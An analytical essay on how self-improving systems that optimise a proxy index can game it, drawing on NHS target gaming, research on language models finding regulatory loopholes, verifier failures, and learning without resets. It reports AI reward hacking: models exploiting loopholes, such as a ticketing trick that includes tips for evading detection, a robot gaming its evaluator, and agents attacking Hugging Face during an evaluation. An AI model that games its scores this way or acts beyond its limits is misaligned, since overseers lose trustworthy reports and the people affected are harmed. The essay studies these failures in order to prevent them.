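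Campbell compared votes with census figures in Chicago. Officials took far more precautions over the votes, yet people trusted the census more. He thought this greater trust was justified, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had decided very little. He admitted that the evidence for his law was mostly anecdotal.

The Lucas critique comes from a 1976 essay by the economist Robert Lucas, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. It concerns the statistical models that governments use to compare policies. Such a model has the form

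y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x the outside influences on it, including policy, and e random shocks. Economists estimate the numbers θ from past data. To compare policies, they change x and keep F and θ as they are. Lucas objected that F and θ summarise how people make decisions, and that those decisions depend on what people expect. A change of policy changes their expectations, so it systematically changes the model too.

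He accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but argued that this is no evidence of how well they would predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, an index's good record from the years before anybody used it is no evidence of how well it will work once people do.

The critique applies even when nobody cheats or cares about a score. Suppose the settlement's common store usually holds 60 tonnes of grain and sometimes runs out, so each of 200 households keeps 0.2 tonnes at home, or 40 tonnes in all. In past records, every extra tonne in the store added a tonne to the settlement's total reserve. The system then promises to keep 100 tonnes in the store, and the households sensibly stop keeping their own, so the total remains 100 tonnes.

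Campbell's law doesn't apply here, because the grain count is accurate and nobody gains by distorting it. It would apply if a storekeeper overstated the count to keep her job. The clinics are an example of both. Auditors and lower stakes help against the pressure Campbell described, but they wouldn't have helped with the grain, where the system would have had to predict how the households would respond or check their cupboards afterwards.

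### Waiting times in the English health service

In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood studied what happened when the British government tied hospital managers' careers to targets. From 2001 the Department of Health published an annual star rating for each public health organisation in England. The rating summarised about 50 kinds of targets, including a small set of key ones, in a single score. Managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, which makes them a useful comparison.

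Reported performance improved dramatically:

- **Emergency departments:** in 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did.
- **Ambulances:** crews were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000. After this became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst reached nearly 70 percent.
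- **Planned admissions:** by March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

The ambulance target had existed since 1996, so the measure alone evidently wasn't enough. Performance jumped when missing the target began to have consequences.

The consequences also encouraged gaming. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a suspicious spike in responses at just under eight minutes. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from other calls. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Doctors reported that hospitals had cancelled operations and brought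 in extra staff while the government was measuring.

In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments without falsifying any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Nobody knows how common gaming was, because nobody systematically audited the data. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole". In the partial checks they cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations had gamed a target. Officially, 96 percent of emergency department patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had been. The survey figure was 69 percent two years earlier, which suggests a real improvement, though a smaller one than the official figures show.

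Later evidence suggests that some of the gains were real. Carol Propper and Matt Sutton compared England with Scotland in a project described on the University of Bristol's page *Do Waiting time targets work?* Waits for planned hospital care fell in England relative to Scotland. Shorter waits, which were not the policy's focus, also fell. If hospitals had cut long waits only by making other patients wait longer, the shorter waits would probably have risen. But the comparison doesn't cover harm outside the waiting list, such as the lost follow-up appointments.

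Targets can therefore work, but meeting one doesn't prove success. Long waits had been a problem for 40 years, and patients would have been worse off if the government had refused to measure the waits. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) raises the possibility that targets work where people broadly agree that performance must improve. Few people defend a year's wait for an operation, but the settlement's residents disagree about much of what they want.

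Managers can also respond to a target by holding back. Bevan and Hood quote a saying about Soviet factories that a wise director fulfils 105 percent of the plan but never 125, because planners base the next target on this year's result. A self-improvement loop would create the same incentive if it set each clinic's next target from its last score.

Bevan and Hood recommend systematic audits of the data, random visits, and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure and when. They illustrate the last point with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method applied to old death records would have identified him in 1988. If he had known about the method and its threshold, he would probably have killed few enough patients to stay below the threshold.

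### Language models in 72 regulatory environments

Language models can also find gaps in rules without being told to look for them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated environments in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before amendments closed their loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 transfer those planted cases to invented worlds.

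Each round of training worked as follows:

1. A model read the rules, the scoring criteria and any patches so far, then wrote plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translated each plan into actions, worked out the consequences under fixed rules and computed a score.
3. Plans that broke a patch earned no reward. The others earned more the higher they ranked, with a bonus for beating the best earlier score.
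4. The system turned each successful exploit into a patch, a written rule against it, which the model saw in the next round.

In one environment, the model had to get a traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible. It proposed booking a longer journey that stopped at the destination and cost less than the direct flight, then getting off at the stopover. It also advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags go on to the final stop, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings, which makes the trick harder to detect. This plan matched nine of the ten amendments on the researchers' list.

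Across the 32 real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the known loopholes. An untrained copy found 53.75 percent when the researchers sampled the same number of plans from it, so training accounts for only a small part of the result. In the invented worlds, the untrained copy did better, at about 61 percent compared with 52 for the trained model. The model's original training data may also have included descriptions of the real loopholes, though that can't explain its success in the invented worlds.

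Gemini-3-flash also judged the exploits, deciding whether a plan used the same weakness that a real amendment had closed. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with the final human verdict in 93. That is good agreement, since the first two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83 percent. But the same model also ran the simulation, so one mistake about a regulation could have affected both the score and the verdict.

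When Liu and colleagues extended five environments from 10 to 100 rounds, the model kept finding new loopholes despite the patches, long after its scores had peaked. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left the underlying mechanism intact, so the model later used the same mechanism in plans that complied with the patch's wording. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

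When the researchers asked the model to check the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. It did best on plans that contained explicit legal or ethical language, and often missed plans that relied on unclear procedures. Refusals also offered little protection, because models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused to maximize a score under the same rules.

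A clinic manager in the settlement could therefore ask a model how to increase the clinic's funding and get the plan to admit mild cases, without either the manager or the model identifying it as gaming. Liu and colleagues suggest that rule-makers should assume people will use AI in this way. They also propose using AI to search a draft rule for loopholes before it takes effect, with experts checking what it finds. The settlement could have tested its funding rule this way before any patient lost a bed. The experiments show only that the mechanism works in simulation, not how much damage it would do in a real economy.

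### Improvements that reverse after deployment

Apart from the patches, the simulated societies didn't adapt to the model's plans. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the surroundings do adapt. It uses the term *improvement fidelity* for how well an evaluator that uses few resources predicts the improvements that occur after deployment.

Let π be the current policy and π′ the proposed replacement. The evaluator, which they call a verifier, gives them the values J_V(π) and J_V(π′). Let M[π] be the world as it becomes once π is in use. The predicted and actual improvements are then

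Δ_V = J_V(π′) − J_V(π) and
Δ_* = J(π′; M[π′]) − J(π; M[π]).

In the clinic example, suppose the new funding also pays for the better nursing. A verifier that assumes the clinics still admit the same kinds of patients would predict 8 more recoveries, but once the clinics change whom they admit, there are 24 fewer. The verifier would make this mistake even if its model of last season were accurate.

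A verifier can also be almost perfect overall and still wrong about every change that a loop proposes. Suppose 100 policies have true values spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and the verifier scores them all correctly except for two neighbours, whose values it swaps. Its average error is about 0.0002, and its ranking correlates almost perfectly with the true one. But if the loop keeps proposing to replace the better of those two policies with the worse, the verifier approves a harmful change every time. Testing a verifier on typical policies therefore gives little evidence of its reliability on the changes that a loop proposes.

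Wang and colleagues looked for such failures in 90 held-out cases, 30 each from Leduc poker, Kuhn poker (both simplified forms of the game) and Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds with several agents. Each case offered several candidate updates and the option of changing nothing. In 51 of the 90 cases, none of the options that scored highest with the verifier was among the best after deployment.

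In a separate test with Leduc poker, updates that had looked good were more likely to turn out harmful when opponents had longer to adapt. The harmful share was 2.5 percent after one step of adaptation and 51.7 percent after eight. A short trial of the clinic funding could likewise look successful if it ended before the clinics changed their admissions.

Real-world evaluation is expensive, so a loop can't test every candidate update. Wang and colleagues propose a rule, PIVOT-KG, for choosing which ones to test. It starts from the verifier's predictions and uses earlier cases with known outcomes to estimate how wrong those predictions are likely to be. It then tests the candidate whose result should most reduce the expected loss from choosing the wrong update, per unit of testing cost. After each test it revises its estimates for all the candidates, continuing until the budget runs out.

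Suppose plan A reliably gains 10 points, while plan B could gain from 4 to 14 and plan C from 0 to 3. The rule would test B, because only B's result could change the choice. Testing C might teach the system more about C, but the residents would still choose between A and B.

The rule worked well in some settings but not in others. In a driving simulator where it could test four of eight candidates, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the tests were spread evenly. It also helped clearly in Leduc poker. In Kuhn poker the difference was tiny, and the main result for Melting Pot was too uncertain to show a benefit. The rule did worse than even spreading in one secondary Melting Pot test and in an earlier driving experiment where it could test only one candidate. Choosing the right candidate to test doesn't help much if the result is too noisy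 to decide between the options.

All of this evidence comes from simulations with a known payoff, such as the winnings in a poker game. Like SEAL's audit, the tests compared the current policy and its replacement from the same starting point, which a settlement can't do. The rule also needs earlier cases with known outcomes to estimate the verifier's errors. The main experiments used 12 such cases for each game and 40 for the eight-candidate driving test. A settlement that changes its funding once a year would need more than a decade to collect 12.

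## What costly resets do to trial and error

A loop that writes game-playing programs could collect a dozen cases with known outcomes very quickly, because it can restart the game at any time. A *reset* returns a system and its surroundings to an earlier state so that the loop can try another change from there. For software, this may only mean restoring some files. The constructed settlement can go back to last season's work plan just as easily, but not to the state it was in then.

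### What a restart provides

Easy resets let a loop run many trials and compare two versions from the same starting state, as SEAL does with the current program and its proposed replacement. They also make failure harmless, since a program that loses every point at Pong wastes only computing time.

Suppose the settlement's system moves half the nurses to the fields for a season. Returning them afterward doesn't bring back patients who died for lack of nursing. Some of the damage takes years to appear, such as a shortage of nurses when the old ones retire and nobody has trained replacements. If the harvest is good, nobody can rerun the season with the nurses in place to find out how much was due to the weather. Residents also remember what happened, and families who lost someone may hide an illness or refuse to take part next time, so even an identical plan would be tried on a changed settlement.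 This is why Rittel and Webber held that planners can try each solution only once.

The same difficulty affects much smaller tasks. *RLVP* (2026) describes an AI agent that phones a bank to resolve a billing dispute. Every call is real and often can't be undone, and the result may come much later. The agent has to learn from very few calls, whereas a simulator could replay a step millions of times.

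### How many seasons a fair test takes

Suppose the residents want to know whether a new plan is better than the old one, and each season's result varies with a standard deviation σ. If they try each plan for n seasons, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

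n ≈ 16σ²/δ².

Detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 256 seasons per plan. With two plans and four seasons a year, the test would take about 128 years, assuming that one season doesn't affect the next.

The settlement's loop is a much weaker test, because it tries each plan once and keeps the one with the higher score. If the results are normally distributed and the true difference is again a quarter of a standard deviation, the better plan scores higher only 57 percent of the time.

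Starting both versions from the same state greatly reduces the number of runs the test needs. If the two versions face the same conditions and their results have correlation r, the test needs about 16(1 − r)σ²/δ² pairs. With r = 0.9, 26 pairs are enough. A game can often provide such pairs, but the settlement can't, because each season's weather occurs only once.

Noise can also hide harm for longer than it hides a gain in the index. Suppose moving nurses to the fields raises the grain store by one standard deviation but untreated illness by only a quarter of one. Detecting the extra grain takes 16 seasons per plan, while detecting the extra illness takes 256. Even a system that honestly tracked both would have good evidence of the gain more than a century before it had equally good evidence of the harm.

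### A small risk taken a hundred times

If each change carries an independent 1 percent risk of irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding failure over 100 changes is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each change independently has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches one half after 69 changes. If a single hidden flaw caused all the risk instead, failures would cluster, and the chance of avoiding them all would be higher.

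A record without failures is weak evidence of safety. If each change has a 1 percent chance of ruining a settlement, the settlement still has a 61 percent chance of getting through 50 changes unharmed. To show by trial alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below 1 percent, it would need about 300 changes in a row without a failure. If the risk really were 1 percent, the settlement would have about a 95 percent chance of being ruined before it finished the test.

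Reward hacking can raise this risk, because dangerous plans may be more likely to pass. For example, neglecting the wells frees labour for farming. Suppose 1 in 100 proposals is ruinous, but ruinous proposals are five times as likely as others to raise H. Then nearly 5 percent of accepted changes are ruinous, rather than 1 percent, and the chance of surviving 100 accepted changes drops from 37 percent to less than 1 percent.

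Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, give the general formula for an agent that never gets a reset. If ε_τ is the risk of an irreversible failure at step τ, the chance of being safe after t steps is

(1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁) … (1 − ε_{t−1}).

If the risk from each change never falls below some fixed positive level, the chance of surviving every change goes to zero, and the agent eventually fails. But if the risk halved after each change, starting at 1 percent, the total risk could never exceed 2 percent. An agent can therefore survive open-ended self-improvement if it learns to avoid danger quickly enough, though it is hard to learn what is dangerous without trying it.

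### Traps

Learning theory measures an agent by its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. A standard guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains why this guarantee is impossible if the environment may contain a *trap*, a state that causes a loss in every later round.

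In her example, an agent has two actions, a and b. Action a earns 1 point per round, but action b leads to a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. If an agent doesn't know which environment it is in and chooses a as its first action with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 50 percent or more, so in that environment the agent loses, on average, at least about half of all the points it could have earned, no matter how many rounds it plays.

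*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) calls the two possible destinations "heaven" and "hell". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise concludes that the general problem isn't learnable, because an agent can get caught in a trap.

Most guarantees avoid the problem by assumption. Some divide learning into episodes and reset the agent after each one. Others require the environment to be *communicating*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. The settlement doesn't satisfy this, since no policy leads from a state where a patient has died to one where she is alive.

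A less obvious approach is to judge the agent only on how well it does from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent in hell counts as successful by this standard, because no action available there is better than any other. The settlement's loop evaluates itself in much the same way. If it ruins the only spring and H collapses, it can still compare the next two plans from that collapsed state and record an improvement.

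Kosoy adds that algorithms with guarantees for broad enough classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. This is acceptable in a game, but she points out that it isn't in surgery.

### Asking someone who knows

An agent can learn about a danger without experiencing it if somebody else already knows about it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask a *mentor* what to do, as an AI doctor might ask a human doctor. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. Ordinary learning theory adds payoffs, so later success can make up for a mistake, but when payoffs are multiplied, a single zero makes the total zero regardless of what the agent does later.

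The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where advice about one is no help in the others. An agent that asks about only a few sections has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, but there are so many that the chance of survival goes to zero.

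The positive result needs further assumptions, mainly *local generalization*, which means that advice about one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent is in situation x and follows advice for x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations. The agent must also know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn when mistakes aren't catastrophic. For some such sets, the situations must vary randomly enough that an opponent can't choose each one exactly.

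Under these assumptions, the agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. It also asks whenever the mentor has never recommended its planned action in a similar enough situation. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, and so does its total extra risk compared with the mentor's.

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate path, so an agent that ends up in hell gets no credit for acting as well as it can there. They describe their result as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

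The bounds are weak when many features describe a situation. With n features, the upper limit on questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this allows questions in about 3 percent of a million rounds with one feature and 53 percent with ten, though an agent might need fewer in practice. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it must measure the distance between situations perfectly.

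Kosoy's earlier result also relies on an adviser. It assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent can then approach the best possible performance, even if the adviser usually does worse. But her analysis covers only finitely many states and hypotheses about the environment.

An experienced nurse would be a good mentor on the minimum number of nurses the settlement needs. Nobody has the same authority on whether new houses are worth the loss of common meals, so choosing a mentor for that question means choosing whose values prevail.

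Gaming can also stop the system from asking the mentor for advice. If the system describes each season only by grain and houses, a season without nurses looks familiar as long as those two numbers are normal. The system then follows old advice in a situation the mentor never considered. The list of features that trigger a question therefore needs to include care, and the system shouldn't be able to edit that list.

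### Robots that can't start over

Robotics researchers have worked on this problem because somebody has to put the objects back after every trial. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) summarises several earlier methods. Leave No Trace trains one policy to do a task and another to reset the scene. Other researchers combined tasks so that the end of one sets up the next, such as taking a cup out of a cupboard and putting it back.

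Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, tested what happens when people reset the robot's workspace less often. They used two existing models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, and trained them on 16 simulated tasks in which the robot puts an object on a plate or similar target.

| Scene reset during training | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
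|---|---|---|
| Before every task | 65% | 65% |
| Every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| Every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

Between resets, the robots scattered objects until some were out of reach, which left them little to learn from. The most effective remedy was a scripted check that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or moved out of reach. When this check was combined with returning the robot's arm to its usual position between tasks, SpatialVLA's success rate rose from 14 to 64 percent. The check was still the best method when each method was allowed 1,000 resets. Teaching the robot to tidy up didn't help, because tidying was as hard to learn as the original tasks and the robot could still lose objects while practising.

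One advantage of fewer resets was that robots trained with a reset every four tasks coped better with unfamiliar arrangements and sequences of tasks than robots that always started from a fresh scene. Easy resets can therefore produce a system that works only when the scene has been reset first.

Shaik and Venkataraman varied how easily a mistake becomes permanent. In one of their simulations, a robot arm moved objects towards goals increasingly close to the edge of a table. The share of runs that ended in an irrecoverable state rose from 10 to 95 percent without resets, but stayed at zero with them. In the study's navigation test, methods designed for learning without resets also got trapped, although one that planned with a learned model of the world eventually found a safe route.

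They also built a reversible version of the table task, in which a tray within the robot's reach caught the falling objects. No run ended in an irrecoverable state, and Shaik and Venkataraman treat this as proof that irreversibility caused the failures. But the tray makes a fall recoverable, so the design partly guarantees this result. Comparing the agents' success rates on the two versions would be more informative.

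The scripted check in *CRONOS* is the most useful idea for the settlement. People with limited time for repairs should spend it on whatever can't recover by itself, such as a contaminated spring or a trade that only one old person still knows. But residents may not recognise an irrecoverable loss until years later, whereas a script can easily detect a cup on the floor.

### Penalties for irreversible changes

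A designer can also penalise irreversible actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two well-known penalties. *Relative reachability* penalises an agent for making desirable states harder to reach. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, on the theory that an action with large effects on many goals probably affects the one people care about.

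*Learning to Undo* (2025) uses a simple form of penalty. If r is the ordinary reward, the agent instead learns from

r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ),

where Φ estimates how reversible the action is, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the price of irreversibility. Suppose closing the settlement's nursing school raises H by 6 and Φ is 0.2. With λ = 5, the penalty is 4 and the change still looks worthwhile. With λ = 10, the penalty is 8 and the system leaves the school open. The method also includes a rollback step for actions that turn out badly. It was one of the methods that got trapped in Shaik and Venkataraman's tests.

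The estimate Φ is another proxy. If the system records only working hours, closing the school looks fully reversible even though the teachers might not return, because the system can assign the same hours to nursing next season.

Learning reversibility from experience has a similar weakness. One method uses the order of events and treats a change as irreversible if it only ever happens in one direction. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that an object resting safely on a table and one lying out of reach on the floor both look the same forwards and backwards in time. The method therefore can't tell them apart, just as a steady index can't show whether a settlement is stable or stuck.

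Researchers now apply these ideas to language-model agents too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent is running, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent violates a limit. Research on unwanted changes by language-model agents has mostly focused on evaluation, for example by replacing real tools with a model that imitates them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which looks at training instead.

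### Simulations and pilots

In a simulation of the settlement, the system could test thousands of plans from the same starting point without hurting anyone. More runs would give a more precise estimate of what happens to the simulated residents, but they wouldn't make those residents more like the real ones. If the simulated residents can go hungry but never feel lonely, a plan that ends common meals could pass every test even if it would leave real residents lonely. The simulation may also miss how people adapt to a plan, which is the problem of improvement fidelity.

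Restarting a simulation doesn't guarantee new information. The simulator in which Wang's kitchen robot gamed its evaluator reused four starting points per task. For more than a dozen rounds, the robot's attempts at two of the tasks were identical from round to round, so the loop kept targeting the same failures.

A test environment also has to contain the effects of what agents do in it. In July 2026, a cybersecurity evaluation led to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and resetting the evaluation couldn't undo what they had done to Hugging Face's systems.

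Small pilots restore part of each advantage. If residents try a plan on randomly chosen streets, they get several trials at once and a fair comparison with the other streets, and fewer people suffer if the plan fails. But a small settlement limits what they can learn. With 200 households split evenly between two plans, the smallest difference they can reliably detect is 0.4 standard deviations by the earlier formula, and larger if neighbours influence one another. A pilot also can't contain every failure, because a plan that contaminates a spring harms every street that uses it.

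The system can make a pilot look good by making things worse for people outside it. It could send the best nurses to the pilot streets, or move long-term patients to a street outside the pilot before the count. Residents can prevent some of this by choosing the pilot streets by lot after the system has fixed its plan, and by counting harm throughout the settlement.

### Small steps and waiting

Staged changes mainly make failure less harmful. Instead of moving half the nurses at once, the system could move one per season while the school keeps training replacements. If untreated illness rises, the residents can stop the moves before the damage gets worse.

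Small steps are also harder to test. If the system splits a change that lowers welfare by 0.25 standard deviations into five equal steps, each step lowers welfare by 0.05. Detecting the effect of one step takes 6,400 seasons per plan, compared with 256 for the whole change. A loop could therefore introduce a harmful change in stages even if the whole change might have failed a test. Residents should compare each stage with the original arrangement as well as the previous stage. They could also have every change expire unless they vote to renew it, so that the system has to justify keeping each change.

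Waiting reveals delayed effects, but it doesn't add trials or show what would have happened otherwise. A system can also game the length of the wait. The plan to skip roof repairs looked good after two years but not after five, so a system that chose the review date would choose the second year. The residents should set the date before the plan starts. Even then, waiting slows the loop. If each change needs five years before the next can begin, 100 changes take 500 years.

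### When doing nothing does harm

All these precautions take time, and delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose a fever from dirty spring water kills four residents every season, and a new water treatment would probably save two of them. Each season of further testing would then probably lead to about two avoidable deaths.

If the treatment also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of poisoning the spring and killing 500 people, the expected loss is half a life, which is less than the loss from waiting even one season. With a 1 in 100 chance, the expected loss is five lives, so one or two seasons of testing could be worthwhile if they are likely to reveal the danger. Residents might reasonably wait longer than these averages suggest, because a settlement that loses half its people may never recover.

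Side-effect penalties can hide the harm done by waiting. Many of them measure an agent's impact against a *baseline* of what would have happened without its action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares several baselines. Using the starting state would penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, so the paper instead uses *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This avoids penalising the same action repeatedly, but it also means that doing nothing never incurs a penalty, even if it lets a fever continue. Marklund and colleagues note that such baselines serve to limit an agent's impact, not to judge how well it performs.

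The system could also exploit the definition of inaction. If a nurse retires and the system assigns nobody to replace her, it has arguably done nothing, yet the settlement has one fewer nurse and more hours for farming. The residents should define the default as keeping essential services running, so that letting a service lapse counts as a change that needs their approval.
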